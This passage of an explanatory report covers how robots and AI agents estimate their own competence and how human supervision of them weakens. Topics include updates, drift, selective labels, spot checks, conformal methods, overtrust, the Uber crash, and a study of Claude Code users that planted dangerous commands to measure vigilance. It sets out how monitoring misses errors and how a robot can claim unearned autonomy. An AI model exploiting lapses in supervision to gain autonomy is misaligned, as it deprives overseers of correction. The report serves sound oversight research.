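| 0.5 | 4 in 20 | 18.5% | 32% | 12 |
| 0.25 | 2 in 10 | 17.6% | 34% | 9 |
| 0 (restarted) | Nothing | 14.3% | 39% | 5 |

Partial carry-over also helps the robot keep learning. A full restart returns the estimate to 50%. With the costs from the earlier crossing example, supervised crossing has an expected cost of 1 + 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. The route by the car park costs 5, so the robot goes that way and never tests whether the update worked. If it instead keeps a quarter of the old record, its estimate is 3/12, or 25%, and the expected cost of supervised crossing is 4.5, so it tries the crossing.

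How much the old record should count depends on how much the update changed the robot's behaviour at that crossing. One way to judge this is to run the new policy on sensor data from old attempts. If it chooses nearly the same actions, most of the old record still applies. If it brakes where the old policy pulled out, the old overrides are weak evidence of how it will perform. The comparison is only approximate, because once the robot brakes earlier, its sensors pick up things that aren't in the recording.

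When there's no good way to choose a weight, a cautious designer could calculate both the pooled and the restarted estimate and use the higher one, which is 19% in the first example and 43% in the second. After a successful update, this would lead to some unnecessary supervision. The approach fits Basich's advice to move a modified robot to a more cautious level and let it earn back its autonomy.

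All of this requires each log entry to identify the policy that produced it. *Recova* (2026) makes that easy by retraining its policies only between rounds of data collection. If a robot's policy changed after every correction, the record for each version would end at its first override. At a rate of 8 overrides in 40 attempts, each record would cover five attempts on average.

### An update can make the robot worse

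Retraining can make a policy worse at tasks that nobody meant to change. Researchers call this forgetting when new training data displace what a network learned earlier.

In *F4R*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from ARMADA's, retrained a robot arm on its own failures without human corrections. An AI model analyses video of a failed attempt and identifies the first error. The system rebuilds that scene in a simulator, varies it, and generates successful attempts. The policy trains on these and the original real demonstrations, then practises in the simulator by trial and error.

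| Task | Before | After first update | After second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup on a coaster | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| Putting fruit in a basket | 65% | 100% | 95% |
| Average | 62.5% | 75% | 92.5% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that a single targeted update can expose or introduce failures that the training didn't cover. The drop for the cup could also be chance. Their standard test has 20 trials per task, so the drop would be from 12 successes to 10, and an unchanged policy with a 60% success rate would get 10 or fewer about a quarter of the time. The later rise, from 10 successes to 18, is harder to attribute to chance. After the first update, 20 trials wouldn't have been enough to tell whether the robot had got worse with cups.

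A robot needs a separate estimate of its competence for each situation. After the first update, average success across the two tasks rose from 62.5% to 75%, but measured performance with cups fell. A robot that tracked only its overall success rate would therefore have claimed more autonomy with cups.

The main defence against forgetting is to keep training on the old data. When Yu and colleagues left the real demonstrations out of retraining, average success was 85% instead of 93.75% under the original conditions, and 86.25% instead of 90% under the conditions that had caused failures. The old data mattered most for what the robot could already do. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) also keeps the experience from all previous rounds in its training data, so that each round adds to what the policy learned before. Keeping old data makes forgetting less likely but can't rule it out, because one network still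 has to fit all the data.

Updates also change which failures remain. In another F4R test, the robot's success rate at stacking bowls rose from 30% to 80%, 90% and 95% over three updates. The failures researchers observed involved the order of the bowls after the first update, their placement after the second, and the lighting after the third. A predictor trained only on the original failures could have missed these later ones, even as the robot became more reliable.

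### Updating the failure predictor with the policy

Liu and colleagues retrain the failure predictor whenever they retrain the policy. Their system first learns to predict how the scene will change after each action. During a task, it uses the robot's current policy to simulate 200 possible futures, each ten steps long. A classifier then estimates how likely these futures are to include a failure. If failure seems likely, or the futures differ too much from the demonstrations, the robot asks a person to watch.

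The classifier learns from the moments just before people took over, so the robot doesn't need to crash to provide examples. In the first round, a person has to watch everything to supply those moments. After each round, the researchers retrain all the parts on the data from every round so far.

This is better than keeping an old predictor with a new policy, but pooling causes the same problem as it does with override counts. If people often took over at a narrow gap in the first round, the old examples still mark that gap as dangerous after the robot has learned to handle it. The system can partly correct for this because it predicts what the current policy would do, but the classifier may still raise needless alarms where the robot has improved most.

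By the third round, the robot and the person together succeeded in 82.9–100% of attempts, depending on the task, compared with 57.5–88.1% for ThriftyDAgger. These figures don't show how well the robot would have done alone. To test the predictor, the researchers compared the time steps it flagged with those at which a person intervened. They divided the number of steps in both sets by the number in either. If each set had ten steps and they shared four, the score would be 4/16, or 0.25. The predictor scored between 0.21 and 0.32, while the competing methods scored between 0.04 and 0.20.

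That is a clear improvement, but agreement is still modest, and it doesn't measure calibration. Liu and colleagues didn't report a calibration measure after each update, and they used only one person per task.

In each round, ARMADA uses 30 runs to set the threshold for its detector, FLOAT, then freezes the threshold and tests it on 30 more. This measures how often the alarm is right with the current policy, but not calibration, because FLOAT produces a score rather than a probability of failure. ARMADA reports an average accuracy of nearly 95%, giving equal weight to successful and failed runs. But its table gives 80.2% for hanging up the mug and 94.5% for pouring marbles. Even with perfect scores on the other two tasks, the average would be 93.7%, so the table doesn't match the reported average unless it comes from different runs.

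The calibration runs have to come from the new policy. When Agia set a threshold from the policy's training demonstrations to save effort, false alarms rose significantly. The robot doesn't move exactly like the people who demonstrated the task, so its normal behaviour can look like a fault. Somebody also has to check the successful runs before using them. If the robot closes a box but damages it, and that run goes into the calibration data, the detector may treat damaging boxes as normal. For the campus robot, collecting 30 calibration runs would mean watching 30 trips for each kind of situation after every update.

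EqC's warning comes from the policy itself, so there is no separate predictor to become outdated. The policy starts with a random sequence of movements and improves it in small steps, guided by a learned score. In training, the score rises in a known pattern as the movements get better. If it rises differently during a task, the robot is probably in a situation that its training didn't cover. The robot asks for help if this happens several times in a row.

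In simulation, this caught 77.9% of failures, with false alarms on 8.5% of successful runs. The researchers chose the threshold for simulation using a separate tenth of the runs, but kept it at 0.2 throughout the retraining experiments on the real robot. A warning from the current policy is always up to date, but the same score can mean something different after retraining. If an update halved all the scores, a failure that used to score 0.3 would score 0.15 and raise no alarm. The very high success rates after retraining suggest that nothing so drastic happened on those two tasks, but Zhang and colleagues leave further work on calibration under repeated retraining to the future.

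## How does a robot's self-assessment drift while it is in use?

A robot's estimates of its own competence can also go out of date when its software hasn't changed, because weather, building work, worn parts and new supervisors all affect how often it needs help. The growing error, called drift, can make the robot too cautious, which wastes people's time, or too confident, which can get someone hurt.

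### How old estimates become wrong

Suppose the campus robot learned one crossing in a dry September, when supervisors took over on 5% of its attempts. In January the crossing is icy, and they would take over on 40%. Unless the robot's planner includes the weather, it still predicts 5%, which is overconfident. A robot that learned the crossing in January would be too cautious by April. Because winter returns every year, adding weather to the planner as a feature makes more sense than relearning the crossing each season.

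Changes to the layout are often sudden and local, so the records from other crossings still apply. A builder's fence that hides approaching cars makes the robot's old estimate of its competence at that crossing too high, while new traffic lights make it too low.

Wear usually makes a robot worse gradually and everywhere at once, so its old estimates overstate its competence. Keeping separate records for each place can hide the decline. Suppose worn brakes raise the override rate from 5% to 8% at each of 50 crossings, and the robot makes 20 supervised attempts at each. The expected number of overrides at a single crossing rises from 1 to 1.6, which is too small a change to notice. Across all 50 crossings it rises from 50 to 80, far more than chance would explain, so a designer should track the overall rate as well as the local ones. After a repair, the records made while the robot was worn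 make it too cautious.

A new supervisor changes the robot's competence directly, because the competence-aware model defines competence by how people respond. If a nervous supervisor replaces a relaxed one, the robot gets more overrides than it expects, and in the reverse case it asks for more help than it needs. The supervisor's skill matters too. In the ice example from Mahmud and colleagues, an operator's true chance of getting across drops sharply if the experts leave, but the older model's estimate stays at about half.

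Plain counting corrects such errors slowly. Suppose the robot has made 200 attempts at a crossing, with 10 overrides, when the builder's fence goes up and the true override rate jumps from 5% to 40%. If a supervisor is present for every attempt, the counting rule from the crossing example needs about 78 more attempts before its estimate passes 15%, the limit for unsupervised driving in the navigation simulation.

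### When the feedback stops

A robot that has learned its job may no longer have a supervisor present. In the 2020 campus simulation by Basich and colleagues, a robot that repeated one delivery began by asking for approval for 45.8% of its actions. By delivery 25, it was taking half its actions under supervision. At deliveries 100 and 150 it used neither approval nor supervision, and it ended with 12.5% of its actions under manual control and 87.5% unsupervised. They note that this pattern reflects the costs in that simulation and won't appear everywhere.

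In the 2020 model, neither manual control nor unsupervised action produces any feedback, so the trained robot was getting none on those deliveries. If the robot underestimates its ability to open a door, a person opens it every time, and the robot never learns that it could now do so itself. If it overestimates its ability to make a crossing, it keeps crossing alone until there is an accident. The model's four feedback signals don't include accidents, so an engineer would have to add the accident to the record. The robot also stops exploring once one more feedback signal seems to have almost no value, which is a mistake if people's responses can change.

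Without a supervisor, the robot can still time its own trips and detect wheel slip, so it may notice ice or worn tyres. But it can't measure whether a supervisor would have stopped it from cutting in front of a cyclist.

### The selective labels problem

Statisticians call this kind of gap the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) defines it as the lack of observed outcomes under one of the possible decisions. An employer, for example, sees how well people do a job only if it hires them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail decisions, where the data include reoffending outcomes only for defendants whom a judge released. The delivery robot lacks outcomes at both ends of the scale, for the situations it leaves to people and for those it handles alone.

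The remaining feedback can make the override rate look too high or too low. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 crossings, and a supervisor would want to override half of the 100 icy ones and 2% of the 900 dry ones. The true rate is 6.8%. If the supervisor watches every icy crossing and 100 dry ones, the robot records 52 overrides in 200 attempts, or 26%. If the supervisor stays home on icy days and watches only dry crossings, the recorded rate is about 2%.

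Testing the robot on its recorded attempts wouldn't reveal the error, because those records have the same gap. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) makes this point about medical predictions, citing earlier work by Lakkaraju and others. If the robot records ice, a statistician can correct the imbalance by giving underrepresented crossings more weight. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), that correction fails when something unrecorded influences both the decision and the outcome. For instance, a supervisor might start watching because of a crowd the robot can't see. Where there is no feedback at all, a model can only extrapolate, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) adds that nobody can then assess its accuracy.

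*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (Tu and Giesecke, 2026) works out how much partial feedback can show about prediction errors, and the same arithmetic applies to overrides. Suppose a supervisor watches 20% of crossings and overrides 10% of those, which is 2% of all crossings. The other 80% might all have been fine, or might all have needed an override, so the share of crossings that needed one could be anywhere from 2% to 82%. More data of the same kind can't narrow this range. But if the supervisor picked the watched crossings at random, those crossings are a fair sample of the rest, and the best estimate is 10%.

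### Paying for feedback

A designer can therefore have a supervisor watch a random sample of the crossings the robot would normally make alone. The table uses the earlier costs (1 for supervision and 10 for an override) and an override rate of 5%, so each check costs 1.5 on average. It assumes that a watching supervisor catches every bad crossing.

| Share of crossings checked | Average cost per 100 crossings | Bad crossings missed before the first one caught |
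|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 99 |
| 5% | 7.5 | 19 |
| 10% | 15 | 9 |
| 20% | 30 | 4 |

The averages in the last column don't depend on how often bad crossings happen. With checks on 5% of crossings, each bad crossing has a 1 in 20 chance of being seen, so on average 19 go unseen before one is caught. That may be acceptable if a bad crossing means the robot stops awkwardly in the road. It isn't acceptable if the robot nearly hits somebody, and in that case the crossing should stay supervised.

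Basich and colleagues consider it an advantage of their system that people never give feedback just to provide information. Spot checks reduce this advantage but let the robot detect change.

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, studied how often a system should ask for the right answer when acting brings no feedback. In each round, their system either asks or acts on a list of plausible answers without ever learning whether the list contained the right one. It chooses at random when to ask. After each question, it calculates how every possible threshold for including answers in the list would have performed, then scales up the result to account for the rounds in which it didn't ask. Over *T* rounds, it asks in an expected share of T^(−1/3), which is 10% of 1,000 rounds or 1% of a million. On average, the share of rounds in which it acts on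 a list containing the right answer falls short of the target by an amount that shrinks at the same rate.

They also prove that, in the worst case, choosing when to ask works no better than asking at random. The result applies to a sequence of situations fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover people who react to the robot. If students learn that the robot always stops for them, more of them may step out in front of it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* deals with the harder case where a model affects both the population and which outcomes anyone sees.

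Scheduled runs are easier to staff than random checks, and they can target known changes, such as the first frost, new tyres or a new supervisor. They can also cover rare situations that random checks usually miss. If a supervisor checks a random 5% of attempts, a door the robot uses three times a month will be checked only about once every seven months. But if every scheduled run takes place on a weekday morning, the robot learns nothing from them about Saturday nights, so a designer should combine scheduled runs with random checks.

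Where a person normally takes control, the robot can get feedback without acting, by recording what it would have done and comparing that with what the person did. A designer could use this comparison to identify doors worth trying again under supervision, but couldn't tell from it whether the robot's push would have opened the door.

### Forgetting and change detection

New feedback only helps if old records don't drown it out. With exponential forgetting, the robot updates its estimate after each attempt like this:

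new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × latest result

The latest result is 1 for an override and 0 otherwise. Each attempt counts 1% less than the one after it, which gives the estimate an effective memory of about 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 attempts. When the fence goes up and the override rate jumps from 5% to 40%, the estimate passes 15% after about 34 attempts, compared with 78 for plain counting.

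With a discount of 0.9, the estimate is based on only about the last ten attempts and passes 15% after about four. But a single override raises it from 5% to 14.5%, and a second straight afterwards raises it to 23%. The robot would keep losing and regaining permission to cross alone because of ordinary bad luck.

Forgetting after each attempt doesn't change the estimate of a robot that gets no feedback. The designer can instead discount old records each day. Suppose the robot has 10 overrides in 200 attempts and both counts shrink by 1% a day. The counting rule's estimate of the override rate then moves back towards its starting value of 50%. After 334 days without feedback, the estimate rises above 15%, and the robot goes back to supervision. A 3% daily discount would shorten this to about 110 days.

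A change detector tests whether the old record still applies. One standard method, the cumulative sum test, keeps a running score that compares the old override rate with a possible new one. If the old rate is 5% and the possible new rate is 40%, each override adds ln(0.40/0.05) = 2.08 to the score, and each attempt without one subtracts 0.46. The score never falls below zero, and the robot raises an alarm when it reaches 4, for example after two overrides in a row. On average, the alarm comes about seven attempts after the rate jumps to 40%, and false alarms occur about once every 330 attempts while the rate stays at 5%. After an alarm, the robot can discard the old record for that crossing and return to supervision.

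The designer has to guess how big the change will be. If worn brakes raise the override rate from 5% to 10%, this detector's score still tends to fall, as it does for any rate below about 18%. A second detector tuned to a smaller change would pick up slow wear, but it would need more attempts. The score also can't show whether the brakes, the road or the supervisor has changed, so the log should record who was supervising.

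Spot checks slow all of this down. If a supervisor watches 5% of crossings, the robot needs about 140 crossings to get seven supervised attempts, and 680 to get the 34 that exponential forgetting requires.

### Adaptive conformal inference

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) extends conformal prediction, whose ordinary guarantee requires new data to resemble the stored data. The extended method corrects for changes in the data without estimating what changed.

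Suppose the campus robot chooses a speed for each crossing and adds a margin on either side, which should include the supervisor's preferred speed 90% of the time. It has stored 100 past differences between the two speeds, and it starts with the 90th smallest as its margin. After each crossing, it updates a working error rate, α_t:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target error rate, 10%, and err_t is 1 if the supervisor's speed was outside the margin and 0 otherwise. The step size γ, which is 0.05 in the table, sets how fast the robot adapts.

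| Crossing | α_t | Margin | Supervisor's speed | Next α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90th smallest difference | Inside | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 90th smallest | Outside | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94th smallest | Outside | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 99th smallest | Outside | −0.030 |
| 5 | −0.030 | Unlimited | Inside | −0.025 |

One miss lowers α_t by 0.045 and one success raises it by 0.005, so nine successes offset one miss. This pushes the long-run error rate towards one in ten. When α_t falls below zero, the margin includes every speed. It then can't miss, but it also gives the robot no guidance, so the robot should hand over control.

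Gibbs and Candès prove that after *T* rounds, the observed error rate is within (0.9 + γ) / (γT) of a 10% target if the method starts at 10%. For γ = 0.05, this bound is 19 percentage points after 100 crossings and 1.9 after 1,000. For γ = 0.005, which they used in their experiments, it is about 18 points after 1,000 rounds. A larger step size gives a tighter guarantee and faster adaptation, but it also makes the margin swing more.

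The guarantee holds however the data change, but only as an average over time. The robot could make nearly all its errors in one icy week and still meet the target over a year. When Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility, the error rate over two-year periods stayed close to the target, including for Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis. The method did well on all 12 stocks they tested. A version without the adaptive step performed badly on the four stocks they present, which they chose because it failed on them. Basing each update on a weighted average of past errors, with a discount of 0.95, gave smoother but otherwise almost identical results.

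### When feedback arrives only sometimes

Adaptive conformal inference needs to know after every round whether it made an error. A robot with occasional supervision could skip the update when it gets no feedback, but then it would adapt more slowly. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, compensate by taking larger steps when feedback is rarer. Their method, intermittent quantile tracking, adjusts the margin *q* itself:

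q_(t+1) = q_t + (γ_t / p_t)(err_t − α) obs_t

Here obs_t is 1 if the robot gets feedback and 0 otherwise, and p_t is the probability of getting it. Suppose γ is 0.01 m/s, the target error rate is 10%, and the robot gets feedback on 20% of crossings. An observed miss widens the margin by 0.045 m/s, an observed success narrows it by 0.005 m/s, and a crossing without feedback doesn't change it. With constant feedback, the steps would be 0.009 and 0.001 m/s. The steps are five times as large but happen a fifth as often, so the average change is the same. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) identifies this as inverse probability weighting, a standard way to handle missing data. The disadvantage is that one odd answer from a supervisor moves the margin five times as far.

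In Zhao and colleagues' system, the robot gets feedback when a person steps in or when its margin gets too wide and it asks a question. If the margin is too narrow, the robot doesn't ask, and only a person stepping in can widen it. The method therefore doesn't solve the loss of feedback when the robot works unsupervised. It needs the probability of feedback to stay above zero, which random spot checks can ensure.

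With a constant step size γ, Zhao and colleagues' formula puts the long-run error rate within (B/γ + 1/p) / T of the target, where B is the largest possible difference in speed, p is the lowest probability of feedback, and T is the number of crossings. If B is 1 m/s and γ is 0.01 m/s, the error rate after 1,000 crossings can differ from the target by up to 10.5 percentage points when p is 20%, and by up to 20 points when p is 1%. They acknowledge that real deployments don't run forever, so a long-run guarantee has limited practical value.

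They state this as a limit on the errors in any run, but their proof averages over the random timing of the feedback. So *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) describes the closely related intermittent version of adaptive conformal inference as guaranteeing expected coverage. An individual robot with a 20% chance of feedback at each crossing has about an 11% chance of getting none in ten crossings, and its margin then stays the same however wrong it is. The limit for Wang and colleagues' own method also loosens as the lowest feedback probability falls. They tested the method on locating devices inside three buildings, with feedback probabilities of 50%, 30% and 10%, and the error rate approached the 10% target.

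A more serious problem arises if feedback depends on whether the robot made an error. Suppose supervisors respond to half of the robot's misses but only a tenth of its successes, because misses attract attention. The updates then balance at a true error rate of about 2%, so the robot is more cautious than intended. If supervisors instead respond to a tenth of the misses and half of the successes, perhaps because the misses happen in snow when nobody is watching, the true error rate settles at about 36%, even though the robot's observed error rate would be 10% in both cases.

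Tu and Giesecke prove their own long-run guarantee only for feedback that arrives at random, although their method still worked in tests where they deliberately broke this assumption. The method also uses information from similar cases, so a fleet could use one robot's supervised crossings to adjust another's margin. They tested it on financial, retail and electricity data. For hourly share prices with feedback on 20% of rounds, the method's ranges contained the true value 85% of the time in the tenth of shares with the worst results, against a target of 90%. The figure was 81% without the weighting by similarity and 64% for ordinary split conformal prediction. They also prove that the data can't show whether cases are similar enough, so a fleet operator would have to assume that two robots or two crossings are alike.

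Other papers address other limits on feedback. If the robot shows someone a list of doors, that person can pick the right one only if it is on the list. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) covers this kind of feedback. Feedback can also arrive late, as when someone complains a week after the robot blocked a ramp. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses which past predictions to keep tracking, and for how long, when a system can't follow up on all of them.

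Zhao and colleagues tested their method in a simulation where a robot arm learned from an expert where to put a cup. After several sessions, the simulated expert's preference changed to a different place. In that session, the share of steps on which the expert helped rose from about 20% to 60%. It stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger, a method that asks for help when several policies disagree. The new method's error rate peaked at 40% and settled at 20%, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 100% and settled at 40%. The new method's final error rate was still twice the 10% target in the paper's other tests.

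The method had an advantage only when the expert changed. When the researchers changed the robot's starting position, all the methods did about equally well, so the results support using this method for new supervisors more than for new surroundings.

In the laboratory, a real robot arm learned to wipe a line off a whiteboard, and the person controlling it switched from straight strokes to a zigzag. The robot asked for more help after the switch, and its retrained policy produced a more distinct zigzag than policies trained with EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger. The interface prompted the person for feedback at random 20% of the time, so the test satisfied the assumption that real supervisors are most likely to violate. The method resets its margins at the start of every session, so a delivery robot using it would have to relearn each morning that its brakes were worn.

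## How does overtrust distort what the robot learns?

Spot checks reveal a robot's mistakes only if the supervisor notices them. Suppose the campus robot has crossed the same road safely for weeks, and its supervisor has started answering messages during the crossings. If the robot then pulls out and a cyclist has to brake, the supervisor doesn't intervene. The robot records another crossing without an override and raises its estimate of its own competence, even though it made a mistake.

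Overtrust, which means relying on a system more than its actual performance warrants, can develop through a loop. When the robot does well, the supervisor watches less closely and overrides fewer of its mistakes. The competence model treats the missing overrides as evidence of skill, and the robot requests more autonomy.

### Overrides depend on skill and vigilance

Vigilance is the probability that a supervisor notices a bad action and intervenes in time. If *p* is the share of the robot's actions that are bad and *v* is the supervisor's vigilance, then:

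override rate = p × v

uncaught error rate = p × (1 − v)

| | Attentive supervisor | Inattentive supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 10% | 10% |
| Vigilance | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Overrides | 9% | 3% |
| Uncaught errors | 1% | 7% |

The robot drives no better in the second column than in the first. It seems three times better when judged by its overrides, but uncaught errors have risen sevenfold.

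This difference can determine whether the robot keeps its supervisor. In one of their driving simulations, Basich and colleagues allowed unsupervised operation once the likelihood of an override fell below 5%. Under the counting rule from the crossing example, the attentive supervisor's nine overrides in 100 attempts give an estimate of 9.8%, and the inattentive supervisor's three give 3.9%. The robot with the inattentive supervisor would qualify to cross alone, and then nobody would catch its bad actions. More data wouldn't help, because the estimate would settle at 3%, which is still below the threshold.

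A supervisor can watch a robot less without overtrusting it if the robot has improved enough. If the robot's bad-action rate fell from 10% to 1%, a supervisor with a vigilance of 0.3 would miss errors on 0.7% of actions, which is better than the original uncaught-error rate of 1% and takes less effort. But the robot has to become about seven times better to make up for that loss of vigilance. If its bad-action rate fell only to 2%, uncaught errors would rise to 1.4% of actions, even though the robot made a fifth as many mistakes.

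### Measuring vigilance separately

An override rate depends on both how often the robot acts badly and how often the supervisor catches it, so the designer needs a second measurement to separate the two. One option is to plant errors and count how many the supervisor catches. Suppose a remote operator catches 6 of 20 planted errors, which puts vigilance at 30%. Dividing the 3% override rate by 0.3 gives a bad-action rate of 10%. With only 20 tests, though, the operator's true vigilance could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%, which puts the bad-action rate between about 6% and 25%.

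The designer could also have a second person review recordings. Suppose the supervisor makes 30 overrides in 1,000 crossings. A reviewer who sees each crossing only up to the point of any takeover marks 50 as bad, and the supervisor had overridden 15 of those. The supervisor therefore caught about 30% of the bad crossings, so there were probably about 100 in total. This estimate works even if the reviewer misses half of the bad crossings, as long as the two people's mistakes are independent. If both tend to miss the same cyclists in the dark, the method overestimates the supervisor's vigilance and makes the robot look better than it is.

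Both calculations assume that every override responds to a bad action. If supervisors also take over out of impatience or habit, the designer has to remove those overrides from the count first.

### Following a robot that has already failed

People may keep relying on a robot even after seeing it fail. Robinette, Li and colleagues tested this in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) by having people interact with a robot in an ordinary task and then in a staged fire. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and didn't tell them the study's true purpose. Each volunteer followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room while a hidden researcher controlled it. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove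 in a circle twice. For others, it stopped, and an experimenter said that it had broken down.

The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. Everyone followed it, however well it had performed before, although Robinette's team had expected people to ignore a robot that had already failed. Volunteers questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

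If a guide robot had treated being followed as approval, it would have learned that its directions were good, even from people it had just led to the wrong room.

The volunteers may not have been foolish to follow the robot. It pointed to a real exit, and someone who doesn't know the building might reasonably assume that an emergency robot knows a safer way out. The researchers suggest that the volunteers, under time pressure, may have seen it as an authority figure. In simulation studies without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, so the experiment's result may not carry over to a quiet crossing.

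Later work hasn't resolved the disagreement. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) reviews earlier research and notes that some studies find that a robot's performance raises or lowers people's trust, while others find that people quickly come to overtrust automated systems. *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (Wagner, 2024) reports that people still tend to overtrust robots during evacuations. Wagner also worked on the 2016 study, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

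### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car and its operator were doing.

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the design relied on the operator to take over at that point. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. An investigator quoted in Transport Topics said that she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance down lasted from about six seconds to about one second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start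 to respond in time to prevent the crash.

The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Even if the car had made no dangerous mistakes on those trips, there would still be a 5% chance that it makes one on more than 4% of trips. That record is far too weak to justify watching television, but a person in the car may well take it as proof that the car is safe.

The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting an automated system's failures when those failures are rare. People can therefore become less vigilant because the robot is improving, which gives the earlier calculation with a 2% bad-action rate practical relevance. The agency had also found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to two crashes of partly automated cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in January 2018.

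Uber had made the problem worse. About five months before the crash, it went from two operators per car to one, partly because a new tablet had made recording events easier. Cameras faced the operators, but managers rarely checked the videos, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. From April 2017 to February 2018, those checks identified 18 operators who had used their phones. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. She had no reprimands and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. A lack of reprimands is weak evidence that an operator was attentive if nobody checked her videos, just as a lack of overrides is weak evidence that a robot is competent if nobody was watching it.

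The investigation is evidence of the fall in vigilance but not of the whole loop, because Uber's staff, rather than a competence model, chose where the car drove itself. One crash also can't show how often operators stop watching.

### When an update moves the mistakes

A supervisor who pays attention only in certain places may be making good use of experience. If the campus robot often misjudges traffic at the library gate but rarely makes mistakes elsewhere, it makes sense to watch it closely at the gate. But a software update can change where the robot makes mistakes, so the supervisor may then be watching the wrong places.

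Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied this problem in AI systems that advise people. An update can make the system more accurate but lower the combined performance of the person and the system, because the new version makes mistakes where the person has learned to trust it. They call an update compatible to the extent that it preserves what users have learned about when to rely on the system.

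Suppose the campus robot makes 1,000 supervised crossings, 100 of them at the library gate. The supervisor's vigilance is 0.9 at the gate and 0.2 elsewhere, and it doesn't change after the update.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Bad crossings at the gate | 50 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Bad crossings elsewhere | 9 of 900 | 27 of 900 |
| Total bad crossings | 59 | 32 |
| Overrides | 47 | 10 |
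| Uncaught errors | 12 | 22 |

The update cuts the robot's mistakes by almost half, but the number that go uncaught nearly doubles. Recorded overrides fall by almost 80%, so a competence model based on them would greatly overestimate the improvement. If the model kept separate records for the gate and everywhere else, it would correctly show progress at the gate, but it would record only about five overrides in 900 crossings elsewhere.

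Bansal and colleagues tested current learning methods on three high-stakes classification tasks and found that the updates weren't compatible with what users had learned from the earlier versions. They propose penalizing new errors during retraining, meaning cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In the campus example, this would discourage the 18 or more new mistakes away from the gate. The developer has to choose the size of the penalty, since a larger one can reduce accuracy. However, they found that some updates could be both more compatible and more accurate.

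Those tasks involved classifying data, so they don't show how well the penalty would work for a robot whose actions change what it encounters next. A simpler precaution is to tell supervisors where the robot's behaviour has changed and ask them to watch those places closely at first. Developers need to know where those changes are, and release tests can help find them.

### How people supervise software agents

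Few people supervise robots, but millions now supervise software agents that write and run code. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic examined how supervision changes as users of Claude Code gain experience. New users let the agent run without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

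Anthropic interprets this mainly as a reasonable change in how people supervise agents. A new user checks each action beforehand and rarely has to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. This is plausible for software, because people can test the result before they release it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts less weight on the increase in interruptions, saying that experienced users give agents more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

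The same figures are compatible with overtrust. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that users interrupt only bad turns, and that 6% of a new user's turns and 18% of an experienced user's turns are bad. Interruption rates of 5% and 9% would then mean that vigilance, the share of bad turns that users interrupt, had fallen from 83% to 50%. People who reach 750 sessions also chose to keep using the product, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

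People were also less involved in harder work in Anthropic's data from other companies' agents. They were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. One reason is that approving every step becomes tedious when there are hundreds.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate suggests that the agent had improved, which a count of interventions alone could not show. However, an AI model judged which tasks had succeeded, and a successful task can still include a dangerous step that nobody noticed.

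Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measures vigilance directly. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

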